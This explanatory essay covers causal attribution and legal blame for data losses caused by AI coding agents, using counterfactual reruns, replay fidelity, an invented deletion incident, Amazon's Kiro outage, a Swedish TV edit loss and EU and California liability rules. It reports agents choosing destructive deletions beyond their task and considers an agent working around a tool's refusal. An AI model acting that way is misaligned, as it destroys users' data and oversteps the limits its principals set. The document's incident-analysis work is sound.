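The README file had nothing to do with the loss. Yet resampling the step where the agent read it saves the data in 94% of runs, because the agent then chooses again whether to inspect the directory and which command to issue. Judging steps only by the size of this effect would make reading the README look slightly more important than issuing the command.

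Shah deals with this by looking for the point of commitment, the latest step where redrawing still has a measurable effect, meaning one whose confidence interval excludes zero. In the table, the point of commitment is the destructive command, since nothing the agent does afterwards can save the data. If the agent had written the deletion into a plan ten steps earlier and almost always carried out its plans, redrawing the command would change little, and the point of commitment would be the plan.

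The result depends partly on the number of runs. If redrawing a late step saved the data 5% of the time, there would be about a 36% chance that none of 20 reruns saved it, in which case the investigator would place the point of commitment too early.

The rule also can't settle a dispute about a prompt. It identifies the step at which the loss became unavoidable, but the agent might have issued the same command at that step even if the prompt had been more careful. Only comparing runs with the two prompts can show whether the wording made the command more likely.

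### Two steps that fail only together

Some failures require two mistakes. For example, an agent might lose data only if it skips a backup and then deletes the wrong folder. Testing one step at a time is misleading in such cases. If the investigator corrects one mistake and leaves the other in place, the data survive, so each mistake seems fully responsible and the two shares add up to about 200%. If the investigator also resamples the other step, and mistakes are rare, the data usually survive with or without the mistake being tested, so neither mistake seems to matter.

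Shah uses Shapley values to divide the credit among the recorded steps. Each step's value is the average amount it raises the chance of failure across a random sample of orderings of the steps.

In a synthetic test, a run failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. Write q for the chance that one of these steps goes wrong when redrawn. The exact total effect of the recorded steps is 1 − q², which Shah gives as 0.91, so q must be 0.3. The calculation is then short:

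- With both steps redrawn, the chance of failure is 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09.
- With one step fixed at its recorded mistake and the other redrawn, it is 0.3.
- With both steps fixed at their recorded mistakes, it is 1.

Holding one of the two steps fixed raises the chance of failure by 0.21, from 0.09 to 0.3. Holding the other fixed as well raises it by 0.70, from 0.3 to 1. Each step's share is the average of these two increases, 0.455, so together the steps account for 0.91. The program estimated 0.44 and 0.45 for the two steps and almost nothing for an unrelated third step, for a total of 0.909.

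Redrawing one step at a time would give 0.91 for the earlier step and 0.70 for the later one. These add up to 1.61, more than the total effect of 0.91, because redrawing the earlier step also redraws the later one.

The close match between 0.909 and 0.91 shows that the program calculates correctly. But Shah validated the method only on synthetic models, in which a few lines of code set the chance of each mistake. The demonstrations used mock tools. We don't yet know how accurately the method would find the causes of a real agent's failures.

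### Success by luck

A rerun with a correction may succeed for reasons unrelated to the correction. *CausalFlow* is especially prone to this error because it attributes the failure to a step if any one of three corrections to that step works. The method repaired 42.7% of failed runs across four sets of tasks.

On the two sets that involved web research, a language model predicted whether the corrected run would have succeeded, and nobody reran the remaining steps. The model that wrote the corrections had also seen the right answer, though it was told not to use it directly. Without the answer, the repair rate on one of those sets fell by 21 percentage points. Many of these repairs therefore show that a better-informed agent would have succeeded, not that the original step caused the failure.

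Canale and Soulis measured how often an agent succeeds by luck. They selected failures that the agent tended to repeat, then restarted it from random steps with its own original action. It succeeded in 27.7% of these uncorrected continuations. If someone tried three useless corrections on such an agent, at least one would appear to work about 62% of the time.

They compare each correction with the agent's own action, which they call a paired placebo, to keep this luck out of the correction's score. In one case, a judge model proposed changing the amount of a refund. All five continuations with the new amount failed, but three of the five with the original amount succeeded. The correction seems to have made things worse, but without the placebo it would have looked merely useless.

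In *Repair or Resample?* (2026), Luan, Yu and colleagues examined a similar problem in systems where several agents work together. They reran 536 failed runs from the beginning at temperature 0, with no correction, and the same failure recurred in 68% of the reruns. When they kept everything up to a chosen point fixed and let the agents continue from there, it recurred in 81%. Nearly one in five of these reruns still turned out differently, even though the researchers had made no deliberate change.

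### Restoring the moment before the deletion

A fair comparison also depends on whether the restored run really matches the original one. In November 2026, Pakhomov and Nijkamp proposed a standard for claims that an agent acted as it did because of something in its history. An investigator should meet three requirements:

- Freeze the executable state at some point in the run. This includes the environment and the running processes, with their open files and random number generators.
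- Continue the same agent from that state with its original history and with a history that differs only in the suspected respect.
- Report a replay certificate, which is a measured rate at which restored runs agree with the original run when nothing has changed.

Besides rewriting a prompt in the history, an investigator could correct the agent's earlier mistakes, insert a mistake, attribute the same words to someone else, or replace the history with neutral text of the same length. Neutral text is useful when the suspected cause is just how long the context had become.

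Pakhomov and Nijkamp surveyed earlier methods, including Causal Agent Replay and *CausalFlow*, and found that none reported the certificate it needed. They then used an experiment without a language model to show why a certificate matters. A fixed script called tools in a test environment and retried any call that failed. The tools failed at random, either 5% or 20% of the time.

At each of 24 points, the researchers saved a snapshot, restored five copies from it, and compared how the copies and the original run continued. The snapshots were identical byte for byte, and the five copies continued the same way in all 24 cases. But the copies differed from the original run in 9 of the 24 cases at the lower failure rate and in 20 at the higher one.

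The copies differed from the original run because the snapshot didn't record the position of the random number generator that determined which calls failed. Every copy started from the same wrong position in the generator's sequence, so the copies agreed with one another. When the researchers also restored the generator's position, all 24 cases matched the original.

An investigator who compared restored copies only with each other would have missed this error. An investigator who checked only the final results would also have missed it, because the script kept retrying and always reached the same result. A language model might react differently to an extra error message, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp didn't measure that.

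How restored runs should be validated depends on the claim. They must match the original step by step to support a claim about exactly what would have happened in one run, but for a claim about deletion rates they only need to lose data as often as uninterrupted runs. If the deletion rate is near 6%, showing that the two rates are within two percentage points of each other would still take roughly 1,100 runs of each kind.

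The original incident happened only once, so the investigator can't measure its deletion rate directly. They can instead start new sessions with the same setup, leave some uninterrupted, save and restore others partway through, and compare the deletion rates of the two groups. They can also check the recorded steps. Canale and Soulis re-execute every action before the chosen step and continue only if each result matches the record byte for byte.

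### State that a check can miss

Matching results suggest, but don't guarantee, that everything relevant has been restored. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed runs in AppWorld, a set of simulated applications. They compared the printed output, database changes and final verdict with those of the original runs. When they reconstructed the original settings as far as they could, 42 runs matched. When they also reset the random number generator before each recorded step, 68 matched.

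Most of the mismatches were harmless. In 25 runs, the first difference was in text about when a login token expired. Only four of the mismatched runs showed a difference in the databases.

No check caught a more worrying difference between the two reconstructions. The agent had logged in many times during this run, and every login produced the same token in one reconstruction but a different token in the other. Liu and Lu then ran a short program that logged out with the latest token and tried to edit a playlist with the first one. The edit succeeded where the tokens differed, but the server refused it where they were the same, because the logout had cancelled the shared token. In a rerun of an incident like PocketOS's, a difference like this could determine whether the deletion request succeeds.

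Running programs are easy to miss too. Some coding agents restore a project by resetting its files with Git, which doesn't restore any program that was running at the time. *DeltaBox* (2026) points out that if only the files are restored, a program that is still running may have contents in memory that are no longer on disk. Restoring only the program leaves it working on files that have changed since its state was saved. Pakhomov and Nijkamp had a similar problem in AppWorld, where restoring the database files had no effect, and produced no error, until they also cleared a copy held in memory.

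Replaying recorded results has a similar weakness. Luan and colleagues restart the agents and return the stored reply to each earlier request, after checking that the request matches the record. This reproduces what the agents read without rerunning the tools, but it doesn't by itself recreate files the tools changed. Their guarantee therefore holds only if someone has reset, isolated or restored the outside state. In the invented example, an agent could read a stored listing that includes `data` even though the link no longer exists on the disk.

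The conversation history also has to match the state of the files. Suppose the developer's original message led the agent to move some folders. If the investigator restores a point after the move and then replaces the message, the folders will still be in their new location, but the agent will have had no reason to move them. The investigator should restore the state from just before the message arrived.

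### Four groups of runs for the invented incident

For the invented incident, the investigator restores the machine and the context to that moment, with a copy of the customer data in place of the real data. The investigator then runs the agent 200 times in each of four arms (groups of runs with the same settings), alternating between them. After each run, a script compares the customer records with the copy and searches the trace for `rm -rf builds/*/*`. A script is better than a language model for this because the model's mistakes would add noise to counts that are already small.

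| Arm | Runs that issue the command | Runs that lose the data |
|---|---|---|
| Original message, nothing else changed | 12 | 12 |
| Narrower message | 2 | 2 |
| Original message, link removed | About 12 | 0 |
| Original message, delete tool that refuses paths through links | About 12 | 0 |

The narrower message reduces both counts, so the wording affects which command the agent chooses. Removing the link doesn't change the agent's choice, but it keeps the command from harming the customer data. The safer delete tool also protects the data, by blocking the command after the agent issues it.

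The random draw doesn't need a separate arm because the original arm already varies it. In that arm, 188 of the 200 runs kept the data with the same message, link and tool, so a different draw would usually have prevented the loss.

In this incident, the draw, the link and the tool therefore all pass the but-for test. The message passes too, though with less certainty, because the probability of necessity is at least 0.83 if the measured rates are exact. A single loss can have all four as but-for causes. This one required the agent to draw the destructive command, the link to lead to the customer data and the tool to follow the path, so removing any one of these conditions would have saved the data. The original wording of the message made the destructive command more likely.

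For the same reason, the results don't divide the loss into percentages. Shapley values would, but the division would depend on which factors the investigator listed. Suppose the list contains only the wording and the link. Changing to the original wording adds nothing without the link and 5 percentage points with it, so the wording gets the average, 2.5 points. The link adds 1 point under the narrower wording and 6 under the original, so it gets 3.5. If the investigator adds the delete tool to the list, the same 6 points are divided into about 1.7 for the wording and about 2.2 each for the link and the tool.

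Each arm should differ from the original in only one respect, which can be hard to achieve. Removing the link, for example, also removes the name `data` from any directory listing, which could change what the agent does. It would be better to replace the link with an ordinary folder called `data`, filled with disposable files. Similarly, if the description of the safer delete tool mentions links, the agent may start looking for them, and the investigator would then be testing a warning as well as a tool.

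Changes to a project's files can affect an agent's behaviour with little effect on its results. *Does Code Cleanliness Affect Coding Agents?* (2026) compared agents on cleaner and messier versions of the same projects. The agents completed 91.3% of tasks on the cleaner versions and 92.1% on the messier ones, but returned to files they had already edited 34% less often on the cleaner versions. In other cases, the results change too. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite a test in which coding agents fixed 58.9% of a series of bugs when someone reset the project to a correct state before each one, but only 36.5% when they inherited the results of their own earlier work. Counting commands as well as losses helps the investigator tell whether a change in the files altered the agent's choice or only the consequences.

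The runs with the safer tool should continue until the agent stops, because it might find a way around the refusal. Zero losses in 200 complete runs is evidence that it rarely does so here.

### How other results would read

Different counts would support different conclusions. In each row below, the arms again have 200 runs:

| Losses, original message | Losses, narrower message | Losses, original message with link removed | Likely reading |
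|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 12 | 0 | No sign that the wording mattered; the link did |
| 190 | 190 | 0 | Something other than the wording leads the agent to the command almost every time |
| 190 | 2 | 0 | The wording nearly determines the command |
| 12 | 2 | 12 | The agent reaches the customer data without the link |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | The loss is rare, or the restored state is incomplete |

Equal losses under both messages don't prove that the wording was harmless. With 12 losses in each arm, the original wording could make a loss about twice as likely as the narrower one, or about half as likely. The investigator can say that the test found no difference, and that a sixfold difference like the one in the main example is very unlikely.

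If the agent loses the data in 190 runs under either message, the investigator should look for a cause that both sets of runs share, such as a project rule or a stored note that recommends the command. Another set of runs without that text would test whether it was the cause. But if the losses fall from 190 to 2 under the narrower message, the probability of necessity is at least 0.99, and it would be hard to attribute the loss under the original wording to bad luck.

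If losses continue after the link is removed, that suggests another route, such as a second link or a command that names `/srv/customers` directly. The traces of the 12 losses would show which route was involved. The link would then not be a but-for cause in those runs, though it could still have been one in the original incident.

If no rerun loses the data, the incident may have been a rare event, but a missing memory file, a different version of the harness or a fault that the provider has since repaired could also explain the result. Running the logged command without the model helps narrow down the cause. If the command destroys the restored data, the restored environment probably matches the original, and the investigator should look next at the context and the model.

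### What reruns leave open

Some actions are too dangerous to repeat, such as sending emails, making payments or deleting data on another company's servers. Shah leaves real tools with side effects out of scope. An investigator can replace them with mock tools, but someone has to decide how each one responds. A realistic test of Grigorev's loss would need a copy of his cloud account as well as both Terraform state files. A mock version of `terraform destroy` that always reported success would hide the difference between deleting the duplicates and deleting the live platform.

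The deletion may have destroyed the state the rerun needs. A backup can replace the missing files, but it might be older than the incident, and the links, permissions and login tokens may have changed in the meantime. The provider may also have withdrawn the model.

Cost limits how small an effect the investigator can detect. If the true deletion rates are 6% and 1%, about 210 runs in each arm give an 80% chance of finding a difference at the usual 5% significance level. If the rates are 6% and 5%, that takes about 8,100 runs in each arm. Many incidents won't justify that expense. An investigator can save money by using the model at first only to test the two messages. The link and the delete tool can be tested in a few runs of the command without the model.

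Every rerun is a new event with its own random draws, even one in which the agent issues the same command and destroys the copied data. The counts therefore estimate rates. However many reruns the investigator does, the results can only indicate how likely it is that the narrower message would have prevented the real loss.

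## From several causes to one party's blame

The reruns of the invented incident show that the loss had several but-for causes, including the developer's wording, the link and the way the delete tool works. People who ask who is to blame usually want one name, but more reruns can't determine whom to name, because blame also depends on what each person was supposed to do and could have known.

### Choosing among joint causes

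A fire needs oxygen as well as a match, but people name the match as the cause because oxygen is always there. Hart and Honoré, the legal philosophers behind the NESS test, observed that people tend to pick out abnormal conditions and deliberate human acts. Breaking a rule has a similar effect. In an experiment by Joshua Knobe and Ben Fraser (2008), a professor and an administrative assistant both took pens from a receptionist's desk, though only the assistant was allowed to. The receptionist later had no pen to take an important message. Participants tended to agree that the professor had caused the problem and to disagree that the assistant had.

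In the invented example, requests to clean up build folders are routine, but a link from those folders to live customer data is unusual. Many people would name the link first as a cause, although the loss depended just as much on the command. In a company where such links were common, they might name the command first.

Each party could foresee different things. The developer may not have known that `data` was a link, but whoever created the link knew where it pointed. The agent's provider may know from its own tests how often the model deletes more than a user wanted, but it knows nothing about this machine.

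Duties matter most when someone is blamed for failing to act. Nobody in the company made a separate copy of the customer data, but only the person whose job it was can be blamed for that. If the team's rules forbid links to live data, the person who made the link is at fault. Whoever skipped the review is also at fault if the rules require one for every recursive deletion. Either rule could change who is to blame without changing the deletion rates.

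The breach must also have contributed to the loss. If the reviewer would have approved the command, skipping a required review didn't cause the loss. A person can also cause a loss without being at fault. The developer's wording made the loss about six times as likely, but asking the agent to remove old build folders isn't careless if the developer had no reason to expect the link.

### Experiments on users, models and tools

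Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, tested how people make these choices when an AI system is involved. They gave British and American participants, recruited online, a story in which a user and an AI system both contributed to the hacking of bank accounts. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how much each party had caused the loss, how blameworthy it was and how well it could have foreseen the outcome. They also rated how likely the loss would have been without each party.

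One study, with about 160 participants, varied how much the AI system decided for itself. The mean ratings were:

| Who decided what | User: cause | User: blame | AI: cause | AI: blame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user told the AI to make money by hacking | 82 | 87 | 62 | 47 |
| The user told the AI to make money, and it chose hacking | 51 | 50 | 80 | 74 |
| The AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 49 | 78 | 73 |

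The first row shows how far blame can depart from the but-for test. Participants rated the likelihood of the loss at 24 without the user and 22 without the AI. The difference was not significant, but they blamed the user far more.

Another study swapped the two parties' roles. When an AI told a person to hack the accounts and the person did so, participants rated the person 84 as a cause and the AI 56. So when one party supplied both the goal and the means, participants rated the human higher, whether the human gave the instructions or followed them. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI following instructions as having little freedom to refuse.

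They then split the AI system into a language model, which planned the steps, and an "agentic tool", which carried them out. This study had 80 participants in each condition:

| Who chose the hacking | Rating | User | Language model | Agentic tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user | Cause | 89 | 52 | 57 |
| The user | Blame | 93 | 48 | 50 |
| The AI system | Cause | 25 | 69 | 78 |
| The AI system | Blame | 28 | 70 | 79 |

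When the AI system chose the hacking, the user's rating as a cause was 25, compared with 51 when the story described a single AI system. The user did the same thing in both versions. An incident report that lists the model, the harness and the cloud service separately might similarly make the developer look less responsible than one that refers only to "the agent".

Participants also rated the tool higher than the model that directed it, probably because the tool was closer to the harm. For a coding agent, the same intuition could put the most blame on the harness, which executes the command but doesn't choose it. But the comparison is imperfect because the story described the tool as acting autonomously.

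Another study added the system's developer, who had either ignored worrying safety test results or never run the tests. Participants rated the developer as a strong cause. Ratings of the user as a cause fell, while the AI's barely changed. The published results for this study include a passage that belongs to the study on models and tools, so its details deserve less weight.

The prompt "Clean up the old build folders" resembles the middle row of the first table, since the developer sets a harmless goal and the agent chooses the means. A developer who typed `rm -rf builds/*/*` would be closer to the first row. But an accidental deletion might produce different ratings, because bank hacking is a deliberate crime and the participants' explanations often mentioned intent and broken norms.

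### Amazon and the Kiro outage

In mid-December 2025, Cost Explorer, which Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending, went down for 13 hours in part of mainland China. *An AI coding bot took down Amazon Web Services* (Rosner-Uddin, 2026), a Financial Times article, describes the incident based on accounts from four people familiar with the matter. According to the article, engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, to make changes, and Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees said that the company's AI tools had the same permissions as the people operating them, and that the engineers hadn't needed the second person's approval that is normally required.

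Amazon answered that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said that a role (a set of permissions) was misconfigured, and that the same problem could occur with any developer tool or manual action. It told the Financial Times that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that AI tools were involved by coincidence. Amazon also said, in a statement quoted in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before it acts.

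Both accounts can be true as causal claims. If the role had been narrower, the deletion would have failed, although Kiro might then have tried something else. If Kiro had chosen a smaller change under the same role, the environment would have stayed up. The role and the choice would then both be but-for causes, like the link and the command in the invented example.

Amazon's "not AI" claim goes further, and the argument for it is weak. An engineer could have deleted the environment by hand, but that doesn't show how likely an engineer was to do so. If engineers with that role would almost never have deleted a live environment to fix this problem, then letting Kiro choose made the outage much more likely, but if they often would have, Amazon's description is fair. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Comparing mistake rates is the right way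 to test its claim, but the company gave no figures.

Amazon's account also leaves out what Kiro did. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* notes that the company neither confirmed nor denied the deletion. The employees' account leaves out the engineers' instruction, what Kiro had read about the environment, and whether anyone approved the step. Without seeing the instruction, nobody outside Amazon can tell whether its wording mattered.

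"User error" doesn't identify the person at fault either. If the engineer didn't know how broad the role was, more of the blame may belong to whoever configured it, or to the managers who allowed changes to a live service without a second approval. All of them worked for Amazon, which also makes and sells Kiro, so the company had a commercial reason to prefer the explanation about access. The employees who disagreed were anonymous, and some were sceptical of the tools.

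Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. The Decoder argues that this fits poorly with the claim of simple user error. But review would protect against a bad deletion whether a person or an agent proposed it, so the requirement is consistent with both accounts. In US federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence prevents a claimant from using later precautions like this to prove negligence.

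A second dispute at Amazon shows how freely a party can choose which cause to name. In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four serious incidents in a week. Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*, relays a Financial Times report that an internal document listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents, and that someone removed the reference before a meeting. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice "that an agent inferred from an outdated internal wiki". Less than a week later, Fortune quoted Amazon as saying that the cause was "unrelated to AI" and that its systems had let a user error have too broad an impact. The outdated wiki page, the agent's inference, the engineer's decision and the lack of a limit on the error's impact could all have been necessary for that incident.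 Amazon's later statement mentioned only the last two.

### The Swedish television season

Both sides in the Amazon case accept that an AI tool was involved, but in a Swedish case even that is disputed. On 14 October 2026, the newspaper Aftonbladet reported that the finished edit of a season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show, had been lost about a month before its planned premiere. Örn (2026), in *TV4 skjuter upp premiär*, summarises the paper's sources as saying that the production company had given an AI agent access to the server that held the edit, and that the agent permanently deleted the whole project. The raw footage survived, but the editors have to start again, and the broadcaster TV4 moved the premiere from 22 November to 2027.

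TV4's explanation changed during the day, according to The Insider's *ИИ-агент удалил смонтированный сезон шведского реалити-шоу The Challenge*. The broadcaster first described a technical failure and said it knew nothing about AI. Its programme director, Mia Lindqvist, then said no AI agent had acted independently and the main problem was a failed backup at Mastiff, the production company. By mid-afternoon, TV4 said its investigation had found "the human factor" at Mastiff, "and not AI".

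Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* notes that TV4 kept the details of its investigation private. On 19 October, Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4 denied a rogue agent had deleted the footage. Others can't check that denial, and Aftonbladet's sources are anonymous, so the public evidence doesn't settle what happened.

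Some of TV4's words are compatible with Aftonbladet's report. An agent that deletes a folder because an employee told it to has not gone "rogue" or acted independently, and giving an agent too much access is a human error. Only the words "not AI", taken literally, contradict the claim that an agent deleted the edit. These are the main possibilities:

| What the records might show | Which account would be right |
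|---|---|
| An employee deleted the files and no agent took part | TV4's |
| An agent deleted the folder that an employee had told it to delete | Each in part |
| An agent with a different task chose to delete the folder | Aftonbladet's, although a person had given the agent access |
| A faulty program with no AI in it deleted the files | TV4's first account, of a technical failure |

To decide between them, TV4 or Mastiff would have to publish the server's record of the deletion, including the time, the account name and the program that made the request. The account name alone wouldn't be enough, because an agent logged in as an employee appears under the employee's name. If an agent did make the request, its trace would show what it had been asked to do and what it had read about the folder.

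With a working backup, Mastiff could have restored the edit and perhaps kept the premiere date. Whoever was responsible for the backup could therefore share the blame for the delay, even if an agent chose to delete the files entirely by itself.

### More likely than not

A court has to decide such a dispute even when the evidence is incomplete. In most civil cases in the United States and England, the claimant has to prove that each disputed fact is more likely than not to be true. The court can find more than one cause. Under California's standard jury instructions, a negligent person whose conduct was a substantial factor in the harm can't avoid responsibility just because another person, condition or event was also a substantial factor. So proof that a role was misconfigured would not by itself defeat a claim about the agent, or vice versa.

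Some courts have expressed "more likely than not" as a number. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1995), a US federal appeals court held that people claiming a morning sickness drug had caused birth defects needed evidence that the drug had more than doubled the risk. This threshold matches the lower bound on the probability of necessity, which exceeds one half when the supposed cause more than doubles the risk.

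In the invented incident, the bound is 0.83, so the developer's wording would pass. With rates of 6% and 5%, it would fail.

Failing to meet the doubling rule would not show that the wording probably made no difference, because the true probability that it did can be well above the lower bound. The epidemiologists Sander Greenland and James Robins have long objected to the rule for this reason. Claimants would still lose without further evidence, because they bear the burden of proof.

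A measured ratio above 2 isn't conclusive either. The 95% interval for the ratio in the invented experiment runs from 1.4 to 26, so a court that required the whole interval to be above 2 would not accept the 400 runs as proof.

Judges disagree about how much weight to give such figures. In *Sienkiewicz v Greif* (2011), a case before the UK Supreme Court, a woman had died of mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos. Exposure at work had raised her risk by about 18%, and the employer argued that it was liable only if the exposure had at least doubled her risk. The court rejected this argument because a special rule applies to mesothelioma. In ordinary cases, Lord Phillips saw no objection in principle to treating a doubled risk as proof of causation, but others, including Lord Rodger, doubted that statistics alone could show what happened to one person.

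Even after passing the test, the claimant would have to show that the wording was careless to hold the developer liable. The narrower message is the right comparison only if a careful developer would have written something like it.

### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

Someone bringing a claim against the maker of a coding agent may not need to prove carelessness. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for damage caused by defective products, and it covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Its definition of a product includes software, and the recitals (the explanatory paragraphs before the articles) extend this to software supplied through the cloud. The 1985 directive it replaces still covers earlier products.

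Under Article 6, the destruction or corruption of data counts as damage only if the data are "not used for professional purposes". Recital 22 also excludes data used partly for work. Only natural persons can claim compensation. The directive would therefore not cover the customer data in the invented example, PocketOS's database, the Swedish edit, or the syllabus that William Baude lost, which he used for teaching. The owners of these data would have to rely on contracts and national law.

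The directive would most clearly cover a private user whose agent deletes family photographs. If the user can restore them at no cost, recital 20 suggests that there may be no loss to compensate. Otherwise, the user has to prove that the agent was defective, that the photographs are gone and that the defect caused the loss. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, and one bad deletion doesn't necessarily prove a defect.

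Several rules make this proof easier:

- **Disclosure.** Under Article 9, a claimant who presents enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order has to be necessary and proportionate and must take account of trade secrets. For a deletion, it could cover the provider's record of the requests or its tests of the agent.
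- **Refusal to disclose.** If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, Article 10 requires the court to presume that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction caused the damage during foreseeable use.
- **Typical damage.** If the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect, the court presumes the causal link.
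- **Excessive difficulty.** If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the court presumes the defect, the causal link or both. The claimant first has to show that what is to be presumed is likely. For an AI system, recital 48 adds that the claimant doesn't have to explain how the system's characteristics make proof difficult.

The defendant can rebut all of these presumptions, for example by using reruns to show that a version without the alleged defect deletes the photographs just as often. If nobody kept a log, a disclosure order can't produce one, but the missing log may help the claimant argue that proof is excessively difficult.

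Liability under the directive depends on whether a *defect* caused the damage, so the user's prompt matters only indirectly. The maker can probably foresee a vague request to free some disk space, and a safe agent should handle it. But under Article 13, the court may reduce or refuse compensation if the user's own fault contributed to the damage, as it might have if the user had switched off every confirmation and ignored a warning. A third party's contribution doesn't reduce what the maker owes the user, even if the third party is an attacker who planted text that exploited a defect in the agent.

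### California's AB 316

Under a California law in force since 1 January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue as a defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. Assembly Bill 316 added the rule to the state's Civil Code as section 1714.46. Unlike the EU directive, the law makes no exception for professional data, so it could matter in a claim over a company's lost database.

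It leaves the claimant to establish an existing ground for liability and a causal link, and defendants keep their other defences, including evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In a case like PocketOS's, the maker of the agent could point to the token's broad permissions, and the cloud company could point to the agent's choice. Neither could escape liability merely by arguing that the agent acted on its own.

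Amazon's explanation of the Kiro outage would be allowed under this rule, because the company blamed a person's access rights and denied that autonomy was the problem. A provider that blamed a deletion on chance would be less certain to succeed. Evidence that the agent deletes data in 6% of runs is relevant to causation and foreseeability, which a provider can still dispute. But if the provider argued that nobody was responsible because the model's output was random, a court might well treat that as the forbidden defence reworded. The 6% figure could also help the claimant, because a provider that had measured it would struggle to argue that the deletion was unforeseeable.
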